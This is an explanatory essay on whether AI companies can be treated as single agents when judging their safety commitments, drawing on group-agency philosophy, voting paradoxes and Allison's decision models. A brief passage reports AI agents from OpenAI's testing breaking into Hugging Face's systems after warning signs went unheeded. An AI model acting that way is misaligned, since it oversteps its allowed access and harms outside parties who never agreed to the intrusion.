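# Treating AI companies as unified agents when judging their safety commitments

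## What AI companies have committed to, and who speaks for them

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have made many safety commitments. A safety commitment is any statement, public or private, that a company will take or refrain from some action to reduce the risks of its AI. Some commitments deal with everyday harms such as biased answers. The most disputed ones deal with catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developers' control.

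People usually report these statements by saying that "the company promised". When a person makes a promise, the one who speaks also intends the act and later has to perform it. In a company, those can be different people. A policy director may announce a commitment at a summit, based on a text the board approved months earlier, and an engineering manager who attended neither meeting may have to carry it out under a new chief executive. For "the company promised" to be true, at least two conditions must hold. The speaker must have had the authority to commit the company, and something lasting, such as a written policy or an office with assigned duties, must carry the commitment over to the people who come later. Other conditions may also be necessary, and how well either of these two holds depends a good deal on the kind of commitment.

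### The kinds of commitment

The most detailed commitments are in frontier safety frameworks, the policies companies publish for managing the dangers of their most capable models. Typically, a company names a capability that would be dangerous, tests its models for it, and sets out the safeguards it will have in place before going further. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the research nonprofit METR, lists conditions for halting deployment and for halting development among the usual contents. The original RSP committed Anthropic to pausing under such conditions, but Anthropic dropped that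 commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

A single framework can contain statements of different strength. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to maintaining its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It also makes recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone, and includes a roadmap of targets it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anyone who reports that "Anthropic promised" one of these measures needs to know which part of the document it came from.

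Governments have also collected pledges. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The pledges include red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its flaws) and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies said they intended the pledges to stand until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Much of the wording is loose. For example, it is hard to say what would break the pledge on "empowering trust and safety teams". To score the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average score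 was 53%. They also noticed that the July version covered models more powerful than any in the industry, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, a much lower threshold for a company behind the leaders.

The pledge that 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 goes further. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds. The pledge, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows the companies' approaches to "evolve", so long as they explain the changes in public. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had signed by February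 2025.

Pledges of money or computing power can be hard to check even though they come with a number. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, spread over four years. Outsiders could not see how much computing power that was. OpenAI's employees also disagreed about the allocation, according to a commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the announcement of a website that rates AI companies on safety. The commenter had heard employees outside the team complain that it had too much computing power and they had too little, and said that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had been the one pushing for it. Other pledges are made by individuals. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, as Reuters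 reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If one of them backed out, it would be odd to say that Anthropic had broken its word.

Founding missions are broader and older. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a more definite commitment to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new corporation to adopt the Charter as its principles. The group has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by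 the stop-and-assist clause and to explain what it has done to prepare for it.

Promises are hardest to tell apart from descriptions of current plans when executives give assurances in interviews, essays and private talks. The writer Gwern Branwen came away from a conversation with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in late October 2022 believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had the same impression. Some Anthropic employees later said this had been a priority at the time but never a commitment. Even a chief executive's published essay may not settle what the company will do. Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, and Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing the next month. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets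 the prospectus to mean that the company will carry out only one part of Amodei's programme by itself, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and will leave the rest until the whole industry acts.

### Who can act inside an AI company

An AI company has a chief executive who runs it, a board of directors that oversees the chief executive, and investors who provide money in exchange for shares and usually votes. OpenAI and Anthropic each also have a body that is not supposed to be driven by profit. OpenAI's is a nonprofit foundation, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no day-to-day role in the business. The employees who matter most here are safety staff, who test models and build safeguards, and policy staff, who deal with governments.

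Anthropic's RSP describes in unusual detail how these parts fit together. The company's experts draft a Risk Report, a periodic assessment of how dangerous its models are. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead. The board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards. They need to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously. The board must vote on any change to the policy, after consultation with the trust, but the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret its wording when that takes judgement. The document uses "we" for all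 of these people, although those who can change the commitments are different from those who apply them.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain counts this in the committee's favour but doubts its independence. Apart from Kolter, the nonprofit and the company have the same board members, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit has its own oversight staff. Many decisions are also made well below the committee's level. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI employees traced suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own tests and advised that stopping the test "was not required". In July, agents from OpenAI's testing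 broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard of the earlier warning signs.

Investors with few votes can still influence a company that will need their money again. Amodei acknowledged this in 2025, when he wrote to his staff that investors from the Gulf states might gain "some soft power" through the prospect of future funding rounds.

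Policy staff do much of the talking for AI companies but have little say over what the companies build. The UK government's press release for the Seoul pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes people from 13 of the 16 companies. Only three were chief executives, from Cohere, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. The head of global affairs spoke for Anthropic, a vice president of global affairs for OpenAI, and the general counsel for Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, an outside researcher with the title of safety advisor, spoke for xAI, Musk's AI company. A quotation in a press release isn't a signature, and these people may well have had full authority from their superiors. But readers of the announcement could not have told whether the people who would have to hold back a model had agreed to the pledge.

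How much this matters depends on how concentrated control is. Musk has so much power at SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026, that predicting what the company will do largely means predicting what he will do. Control of Anthropic is more spread out. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company's seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust holds another special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the interests of the trust, the founders' holding company and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders,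 as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* notes. Who would win a dispute is less clear than the percentages suggest. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

### Two views and three questions

One can model an AI company as a single actor with its own goals, beliefs and plans (the unified-agent view), or as people with different aims who act under shared rules and incentives (the individualist view). The same person can use both models at different times.

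The unified-agent and individualist views can give very different readings of the same events. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht discusses three things that happened at Anthropic within a few weeks. The company backed SB 53, a California law that makes AI developers disclose more about their safety practices. Jack Clark, a co-founder, described a political strategy of first making AI systems more transparent and then using what came to light to argue for further policy. And the company published details of a cyber-espionage campaign that had used its coding tool. Critics took the unified-agent view and saw one agenda behind all three. Leicht took the individualist view and thought it more likely that well-meaning individuals had made each decision on its merits. The three events by themselves fit either view.

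The same disagreement applies to OpenAI's public messages. According to the opinion piece *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging*, OpenAI seemed to be telling recruits that it would probably build transformative AI, the public and regulators that it was making nothing dangerous, and investors that safety would cost it little, all at the same time. That looks like duplicity if OpenAI is one speaker, but if recruiters, lobbyists and fundraisers each wrote for their own audience, it is possible that none of them lied, even though the company's messages would still be hard to reconcile.

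People arguing over the two views tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers. One is whether the company is an agent. A group agent is a group organised so that it forms and acts on goals and judgements as a single agent would, unlike the passengers on a railway platform. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI is a group agent depends on how its parts work together, not on whether its leaders are honest.

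Another question is whether the company can bind itself, so that a commitment it makes today will still constrain it once keeping that commitment has become expensive. Being an agent does not guarantee this, since people are agents and often break their resolutions. Being bound does not seem to require much of a mind either. A shell company with no employees can owe money under a contract, though nobody supposes that it has beliefs.

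The last question is whether treating the company as an agent predicts what it does. A chess player can anticipate a chess program's moves by asking what it is trying to achieve, without deciding whether it really has goals. Conversely, a company might be a group agent and still surprise everyone who models it as one, because outsiders have its goals wrong or because a team they had never heard of made the decision that mattered.

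Anthropic issues policies in its own name, and people can judge whether those policies have held up without knowing who inside the company got their way. A common objection is that trusting or distrusting Anthropic is a sort of category mistake, because executives, employees, directors, trustees and investors each influence different things the company does. Those differences do matter for prediction. Anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic will delay a release should find out who decides and what they care about. But someone can believe that every director of a company is honest and still decline to rely on the company's word, since a vote among honest people can produce a decision that none of them would have made alone.

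## When a group counts as an agent

Some philosophers, known as group-agent realists, think that a company can be an agent in much the same sense as a person. They don't believe that it has an extra mind floating above its staff. They agree with their opponents that a company consists of people and the rules those people work under. But they think that people working under the right rules can give the company goals and judgements of its own, which anyone who looks only at the individuals will miss. Their argument has four premises:

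1. Something is an agent if one can reliably explain and predict what it does by treating it as a rational being with goals and beliefs.
2. A company has rules that turn what certain people do into decisions of the company.
3. A company with good enough rules can be rational. It can form true beliefs, keep its judgements consistent and act on them.
4. To stay consistent, the company must sometimes adopt a judgement that most of its members reject, so its judgements are not simply theirs added together.

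If these premises are true, the statement "Anthropic believes that its safeguards are adequate" could be true even if most of the people who decided the matter believe the safeguards are inadequate.

The premise about prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of treating things the intentional stance. It involves assuming that a thing is rational, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicting that it will act on them. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which involves predicting a thing's behaviour from what it is made of. A company is made of people, so predicting its behaviour from its members' motives amounts to taking the physical stance towards it, as Moen explains in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), a critique of realism. Dennett's definition of an agent covers even a thermostat, because we can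 predict what it will do by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, and Dennett was willing to say that in a minimal sense it does. A company can therefore be an agent in this sense without being much like a person.

Peter French, a philosopher who wrote about corporate morality from the 1970s on, supplied the premise about rules. He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of posts and levels of authority and a set of rules for recognising which decisions count as the corporation's. Suppose an engineer signs off the release of a model. If the release procedure gives her post that power, her signature is both her own act and a step in the company's decision, and the reasons for the two can differ. She may sign because she wants to go home, while the company releases the model because it passed its tests. French wanted to show that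 corporations can be morally responsible, which is a further question. Critics replied that the official chart often has little to do with how people in a company make decisions. That matters for cases like the advice from OpenAI employees that a suspicious test need not stop. On French's account, whether that advice was OpenAI's judgement or only the employees' depends on whether the company's rules left the question to people in their posts.

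In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out three requirements for a group to be rational: its beliefs must respond to evidence, its attitudes must be consistent with each other, and someone must be able to act on them for the group. For example, if tests show that a company's model can help build a weapon, the company should come to believe this. It should not plan to continue training while believing that its policy requires a pause. And if it decides to pause, somebody has to stop the training run. List and Pettit's best-known result is that consistency is surprisingly hard for a group to achieve.

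### Three officers vote on a pause

Suppose an AI company's policy is to pause if and only if its new model has crossed a danger threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. Three officers, who all accept the policy, must decide whether to pause. Their honest opinions are as follows.

| | Has the model crossed the threshold? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should the company pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
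| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each officer's opinions are consistent, but the majority's are not. Two of the three officers think the model has crossed the threshold, two think the safeguards are inadequate, and two think the company shouldn't pause.

Under a premise-based procedure, the officers vote only on the threshold and the safeguards, and the company accepts whatever follows. Both premises pass, so the company pauses even though B and C oppose it. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the officers vote only on whether to pause. The company goes ahead, and to be consistent it must then deny at least one of the premises. The vote doesn't settle which one, and this matters a good deal to outsiders, because the company could be claiming either that its model isn't dangerous enough to need the safeguards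 (if it denies the threshold finding) or that the model is dangerous but under control (if it denies the safeguards finding).

The same three officers can therefore commit the company to opposite actions under different voting rules, without any of them changing their opinions. This is the realists' main evidence that a company's judgements are something more than its members' judgements. Someone who knew what all three officers thought of the model, but not the voting rule, could not say whether the company would pause.

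Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts, where a majority of judges can find that there was a valid contract, a majority can find that the defendant did what such a contract forbids, and a majority can still find the defendant not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that it can arise wherever a group must decide connected questions. In one of their examples, three workers who own their company vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each condition gets two votes out of three, but each worker rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. A premise-based procedure would still impose it on them, because it follows the majority vote on each condition.

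One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would avoid this. List and Pettit proved that none can meet four conditions at once:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are complete and consistent.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgements always come out complete and consistent as well.
- Anonymity: every member's opinions count equally, so it makes no difference who holds which.
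- Systematicity: the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

(The 2002 paper treats collective rationality as the goal and the other three as conditions on reaching it, while the 2011 book lists all four together. The theorem applies when the propositions are logically connected, as they are here.)

The three-officer case shows why the theorem holds. Exactly two officers support each of these statements: the model has crossed the threshold, the safeguards are inadequate, and the company should not pause. Anonymity means it can't matter which two officers support a statement, and systematicity means it can't matter which statement they support. So the company must either accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it admits that both conditions for a pause hold and refuses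 to pause. If it rejects them, it pauses while denying that either condition holds. Both outcomes contradict the policy, whether the company uses a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or any other rule that satisfies anonymity and systematicity. List and Pettit prove the same for any group of two or more.

A group that wants consistent judgements has to give up one of the conditions. It can give up universal domain by hiring people who think alike, or by having them talk until their opinions line up, but it can't count on that working. It can give up anonymity by letting one person decide, but then it loses some of what the others know. It can weaken collective rationality by reaching a judgement only when a large majority agrees. List and Pettit calculate that with three questions to settle, the majority must be larger than two-thirds, which for three officers means unanimity. The officers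 agree unanimously only on the policy, so the company would make no finding. If the default is to release the model unless there is a positive finding, the company would release it.

In their book, List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity, for example by adopting the premise-based procedure. Choosing the consistent set of judgements that differs least from the members' own also gives up systematicity, but for these three officers it produces a three-way tie. Each officer's judgements on the three questions have four disagreements in total with the other two officers' judgements, and the only other consistent set has five in total with all three officers'. Whoever breaks the tie decides whether the company pauses.

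Even the premise-based procedure requires people to agree on which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit admit that nothing about the propositions settles this. Most safety policies treat the test results as premises and the pause as the conclusion. But an officer who is certain that a pause would ruin the company might reason just as validly in the other direction, starting from the premise that the company should not pause and inferring that the safeguards must be good enough.

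Many companies avoid the problem by concentrating authority, in two people at Anthropic and largely in Musk at SpaceX. List and Pettit observe that corporate directors generally have the authority to keep the company from contradicting itself. This makes a company more consistent but weakens the fourth premise of the realist argument, because if the company always adopts one person's judgement, every judgement it holds is also that person's. The theorem may therefore give the least reason to believe in a group agent at the AI companies that look most like single agents from outside.

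### Holding a group to its word

The inconsistent votes can be months apart. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence, each time by majority vote. When it has to decide in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes limit its choice. An AI company could face a similar problem. Suppose its board commits it in January not to release any model above a certain threshold until particular safeguards are ready, and in June approves a contract promising a large customer the next model by October. If the company finds in September that the model is above the threshold and the safeguards need another six months, it can't keep both promises, even if everyone was sincere both times. The customer and the regulator are unlikely to accept the explanation that different majorities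 voted for the two promises.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that avows purposes will face this sort of dilemma and will have to make itself consistent as a group, whatever its members think individually. So for Pettit, a group's dealings with other people are a large part of what makes it an agent, and also how we can tell that it is one. In the chapter *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit distinguishes two kinds of evidence of agency: how a thing copes with its surroundings, as when a dog digs where it has smelled a bone, and how it deals with us as one party with another. Pettit thinks that, in practice, only the second kind is good enough for groups. This seems plausible, since it's easy to mistake the combined effect of many people's separate aims for a single aim. For example, a crowd leaving a stadium moves steadily towards the railway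 station, though nobody could make an agreement with it.

According to Pettit (2023), all the group agents we recognise can enter into contracts and commitments. He lists five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of individual members, authorising a voice, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. In a company, for example, the members go along with a common enterprise, accept that certain people or procedures speak for it, and keep what is said in its name coherent. Others can then hold the company to what it has said.

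Legal capacity alone isn't enough to pass this test, since a shell company has legal capacity but nobody to notice when it contradicts itself. To pass, a company needs people whose job is to find out what it has said, compare that with what it is doing, and change one or the other if they conflict.

When a person keeps breaking promises, we conclude he is dishonest or weak-willed, but we don't start to doubt that he is one person. When an AI company repeatedly breaks its safety commitments, another possible explanation is that those who speak for it don't control those who act for it. Repeated breaches are evidence for both explanations, so they should make us less confident both that the company is honest and that it is a single agent.

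Looking at which promises get broken can help to tell the two apart. A company that was dishonest but unified would break promises that had become expensive and keep the cheap ones for the sake of its reputation. A company that lacked unity would break cheap promises too, because the person who was supposed to carry them out had left or had never heard of them. Its lawyers and its researchers might explain the same breach in incompatible ways, and the staff who had drafted the promise might learn from a journalist that the company had broken it. (None of this is conclusive. A unified company could be forgetful, and a clever one could pretend to be.)

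How a company responds to breaking a commitment also matters. Pettit's test is about whether a group can answer for its words, and a group can still do that after breaking its word. If the company admits the breach, explains it and changes something as a result, the breach is weak evidence against its being an agent. If it breaks ten commitments and nobody inside can say who was responsible for any of them, that is much stronger evidence. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its pause commitment openly by publishing a new version of its policy, which is roughly what one would expect from a single agent that had changed its mind. This counts in favour of Anthropic's unity, but gives little reassurance that its commitments bind it firmly.

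The two diagnoses also call for different remedies. If a chief executive makes promises in bad faith, the board can look for a more honest replacement. But if promises made at the top never reach the engineers, an honest successor will break just as many. Someone who says that a company lied about safety treats it as more unified than someone who says that nobody there could have ensured the promise was kept.

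### When the officers don't vote honestly

So far the three officers have all voted for what they believe. Moen argues that realists are not justified in assuming this, and that their fourth premise fails without that assumption.

Suppose the company uses the premise-based procedure, and B badly wants the release to go ahead. If B votes honestly, both premises pass and the company pauses. If B instead denies that the model has crossed the threshold, that premise fails by two votes to one, and B gets the release. C could achieve the same thing by denying that the safeguards are inadequate. The procedure now has no inconsistency to correct, and the result is the same as under the conclusion-based procedure. The choice of procedure, which was supposed to show that the company had a mind of its own, has made no difference. The outcome was decided by B caring more about the release than about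 getting the threshold finding right.

Moen also argues that, under the conclusion-based procedure, officers who care more about the premises than the conclusion would vote to pause against their own opinion so that the company accepts both premises. This half of the argument is less convincing. B thinks that the model has crossed the threshold but that the safeguards are fine, so voting to pause would lead the company to accept one premise B believes and another B rejects. It isn't obvious why B would want that. But Moen's reasoning seems right about officers who want a particular decision and adjust their findings to suit it, and they are the greater worry in a safety process.

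The dishonest vote also leaves the company with a false finding. Two of its three officers believe that the model has crossed the threshold, but the company's official position is that it hasn't. Moen shows that a group can even deny something that every member believes. In his example, three members of a political party all accept that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, for different reasons, so they vote against every premise that might support it, including the one about global warming. When a person gets an obvious fact wrong, Dennett would look for something in the surroundings that misled them, but nothing misled the party. Its members knew the truth and misreported it, and one can find that out only by looking at them.

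Moen cites a theorem by Franz Dietrich and List, which extends a famous result about elections. It implies that on connected questions like these, any reasonable rule other than dictatorship will sometimes let a member get a preferred result by voting dishonestly. List and Pettit discussed two remedies for strategic voting in their book. A group can match its procedure to what its members care about, which helps only if they all care about the same kind of thing. Or it can change what they care about by creating a culture in which people approve of honest votes and disapprove of tactical ones. Moen accepts that if members came to prefer honesty for its own sake, the group would control its own judgements, as realists say. But he doubts that the culture would work, because members would have to know each other's real opinions, want each other's approval, and actually get it for being honest.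 In the three-officer case, the two who might vote tactically are a majority, and they both like the result.

This reply to List and Pettit is strong for a small committee deciding in private, but weaker for one with a larger audience. If the engineers who ran the tests can read the finding, B has to worry about their disapproval as well as A's. Anthropic shows its Risk Reports to many employees, which should make a flatly false finding risky there. This does less to prevent a convenient interpretation, because thresholds for dangerous capabilities often take judgement to apply. B may be able to get the release by reading the threshold narrowly, without saying anything that colleagues could show to be false.

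Moen's objection matters for prediction because whether the company will pause depends on what the officers want, as well as on its policy and the test results. Moen goes further and concludes that we should stop treating groups as agents altogether, which seems too strong if the aim is only to predict. An outsider who treated the company as a single agent eager to release its model would have predicted the release correctly. But the outsider would go wrong later by assuming that the company believed its official finding. A company that thought its model was harmless would have no reason to keep outside testers away, whereas B has a reason because B knows what they would find.

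### Legal fictions and real committees

Economists have often been more sceptical of the idea that companies have minds. In their 1976 article *Theory of the Firm*, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described a firm as a legal fiction that links contracts among individuals. On this view, employees, investors, suppliers and customers each pursue their own interests, and the firm's behaviour is the balance they reach. Jensen and Meckling compared it to the behaviour of a market. People can say that the wheat market "wants" rain without thinking that the market has beliefs. Likewise, "OpenAI wants to release the model" would be shorthand for the terms on which researchers, managers, Microsoft and other investors have agreed to work together.

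It's possible to accept that a firm is a fiction without accepting that it behaves like a market. The first claim is about what exists, and it implies nothing about whether OpenAI will delay a release. The second can be used to predict what a company will do. If it's true, a change in one group's bargaining power should change the company's behaviour, even if its mission, policies and chief executive stay the same. For instance, a company that suddenly needed a great deal of money would become more willing to release a model early, however sincerely its leaders meant their earlier statements. The market view is one of several theories about how organisations make decisions, and it has to be judged against the others on the evidence.

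Against the fiction claim, Pettit holds that group agents are not mere fronts for individuals. The comparison with a market does seem to fail for promises. Unlike a market, a company has a procedure for settling what it will say, and people can complain to it that it said something different last year. The contracts that Jensen and Meckling describe also usually name the company itself as a party. A defender of their view could reply that this is a convenience, which saves each supplier from signing a separate agreement with every shareholder. That would explain why the law treats companies as parties, but not why people inside a company sometimes give up what they individually want in order to keep its position consistent, which is the behaviour that Pettit thinks makes it an agent.

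In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, a critical notice of List and Pettit's book, Sugden (2012) questions whether agents need to be rational in the way the theory demands. People often hold contradictory beliefs and are still agents. A company could likewise go on hiring people and training models for years with a safety policy that contradicts its sales contracts, until some event forced it to choose between them. If so, the impossibility theorem matters less, because a group that fails to meet its conditions may still be an ordinary agent with some inconsistent views. The doubt is mainly about what to call an agent, but it also affects how to interpret a company's commitments. Anyone who assumes that a company must be consistent may be tempted to infer unstated commitments from stated ones, even though the company may not have noticed the implication.

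In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) tested List and Pettit's four conditions against the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules that over a hundred countries have adopted. Drawing on interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor, they found that the board violated all four conditions.

Two men picked the board's first 14 members largely for their similar views, so the board was never likely to hear the full range of opinions. The members still split into hostile camps, known as the "space cadets" and the "dinosaurs". The board withdrew a draft because the draft's definition of a liability conflicted with the board's own framework, even though a standard already in force kept a very similar definition. A few forceful members dominated the discussions, and some wrote text for the supposedly separate technical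 staff to insert into drafts before the board voted on them. The board's predecessor, which risked losing its international standing if it missed a deadline, copied most of one standard from its American counterpart after very little debate about the content.

These findings undermine the step from the theorem to group minds. They don't refute the theorem itself, which implies that every group must violate at least one of the conditions. List and Pettit argue that if a group's judgement on a proposition doesn't depend simply on what its members think of that proposition, we have little hope of understanding the group through its members. But the accounting board's members approved the copied standard because they were afraid of becoming irrelevant, which explains the vote in terms of individuals. Alexander and Morley allow that irreducible group agents are possible, but think that realists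 now have to show that some actual group is one. The three-officer case is open to the same objection. We can't tell whether the company will pause from the officers' opinions of the model alone, but we can if we also know the voting rule, which individuals adopted and apply.

List and Pettit have already conceded part of this. In their book, they say that the independence of group agents concerns what we can know rather than what exists. They claim that outsiders who want to argue with a company, or put pressure on it, will do better to address it as a company than to keep track of everyone inside. They never claimed that a company could change its judgements while everything about its people and their relations stayed the same. On this reading, the disagreement with Alexander and Morley is less about metaphysics than about which method works, which could differ between companies.

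Some objections to realism seem purely metaphysical. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) raises a puzzle about Pettit's idea that a group becomes an agent by undertaking to reason as a group. It's hard to see how a group could undertake anything before it was an agent. Perhaps the founders of a company can do it as individuals, by signing its articles and agreeing to follow them. But a government doesn't need to solve this puzzle to decide whether to trust a safety commitment from a company that has existed for years.

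Even if a company is reducible to its members in principle, the evidence needed to carry out the reduction may be hard to get in practice. Alexander and Morley distinguish explaining a group's decision afterwards from predicting it beforehand. They think individual psychology can often explain a decision it couldn't have predicted, because people in a group bring out traits in each other that nobody would have seen in them alone. Their interviews, which ran from December 2009 to September 2016, also put them in a good position to explain decisions afterwards. Someone trying to predict this month whether an AI company will hold back its next model may have only a published policy, a few public statements and the company's past behaviour.

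## Three ways to explain what a company does

With so little to go on, most people predict what a company will do by asking what it wants. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how well this works for governments, which outsiders also tend to talk about as if they were people. Their standard case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), Graham Allison explained the blockade using three different models of the American government and got three quite different accounts.

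### Allison's three models

The rational-actor model is the unified-agent view applied to a state. An analyst identifies the government's goals, the options it can see and what it expects each option to lead to, then predicts that it will choose the option that best serves its goals. People also reason backwards from what a government did to the goal it must have had. In this account of the Cuban missile crisis, the US government compared six options, from doing nothing to invading Cuba, and chose the blockade because it was a firm response that still gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down. People who think this way are surprised when a government does two things that no single set of goals could explain. In 1967, for example, Americans wondered why the Soviet Union was building missile defences while trying to improve relations, which is puzzling only if one actor chose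 both policies.

In the organisational-process model, a government is a loose alliance of organisations, each with its own routines. Explaining what it does requires knowing which organisations are involved and what they already know how to do. The best predictor of what they will do tomorrow is what they are doing today, so a quick, well-tailored response to a new problem would be surprising. Allison's clearest example is Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 the American fleet's commander in Hawaii had received a war warning and reports that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes. A rational actor with that information would have moved the fleet out of the harbour and sent up air patrols, but the Navy carried on with the same routine as the day before.

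Routines also narrowed President Kennedy's choices in the Cuban missile crisis. He at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force already had plans for dealing with Fidel Castro's government, and it proposed a much larger attack that might take 500 sorties. Its planners had ruled out a small strike because they classed the missiles as "mobile". A week later, civilian experts worked out that moving one would take six days, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

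In the bargaining model, which Allison called bureaucratic politics, the actors are individual officials. To explain a decision, one needs to know who takes part, what each of them wants, how much power each has, and what procedure the decision goes through. The result may be something that none of them intended. One would expect officials' opinions to be related to their jobs, and strong coalitions to beat weak ones. In this version, the military chiefs wanted to get rid of Castro, while Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, at first thought the missiles changed very little. By the time Kennedy got back from a day of campaigning, the advisers he trusted most (his brother Robert, his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen and McNamara) had united behind the blockade. Allison thinks that if the missiles had turned up in April 1961, before Robert Kennedy and Sorensen sat in on such decisions, the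 result would probably have been an air strike.

| Model | What one needs to know | What one expects | What would be surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | Goals, options, expected consequences | The option that best serves the goals | Actions that no single set of goals explains |
| Organisational process | The organisations involved and their routines | Much the same as yesterday | A sudden change without a crisis |
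| Bargaining | The people involved, their aims, their power and the procedure | A result that reflects the balance of power | A strong coalition losing, or views unrelated to people's jobs |

The organisational-process and bargaining models are both versions of the individualist view, but they lead to different questions about an AI company. If the company releases an AI system without an important test, someone using the bargaining model would ask who wanted to skip the test, while someone using the organisational-process model would ask whether anyone was responsible for running it.

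Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, complain that it is often hard to tell what Allison's models assume, and that the organisational-process and bargaining models overlap because both involve people with conflicting goals. They instead sort models of decision-making by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether several decision-makers share the same goals, whether decision-makers are fully rational, and whether they have all the relevant information. Allison's rational actor is a single decision-maker with complete information, which Bendor and Hammond think is much too simple because governments are usually unsure what others can do and intend to do.

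The scheme guards against two easy mistakes about companies. One is to conclude that a company isn't unified because it did something foolish, when it may have been unified but badly informed. The other is to infer a power struggle from a failure of coordination, when people who want the same thing can still fail to get the right information to the right person.

Allison's history is also dated. It recounts how Kennedy refused to offer the American missiles in Turkey in exchange for the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but omits his secret agreement a week later to remove them, which became public only later. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the 1999 revised edition of Allison's book on the crisis neither explained the crisis nor fixed the conceptual problems. The three models are more useful as lists of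 things to look for than as tested theories.

### A coalition that takes its goals in turn

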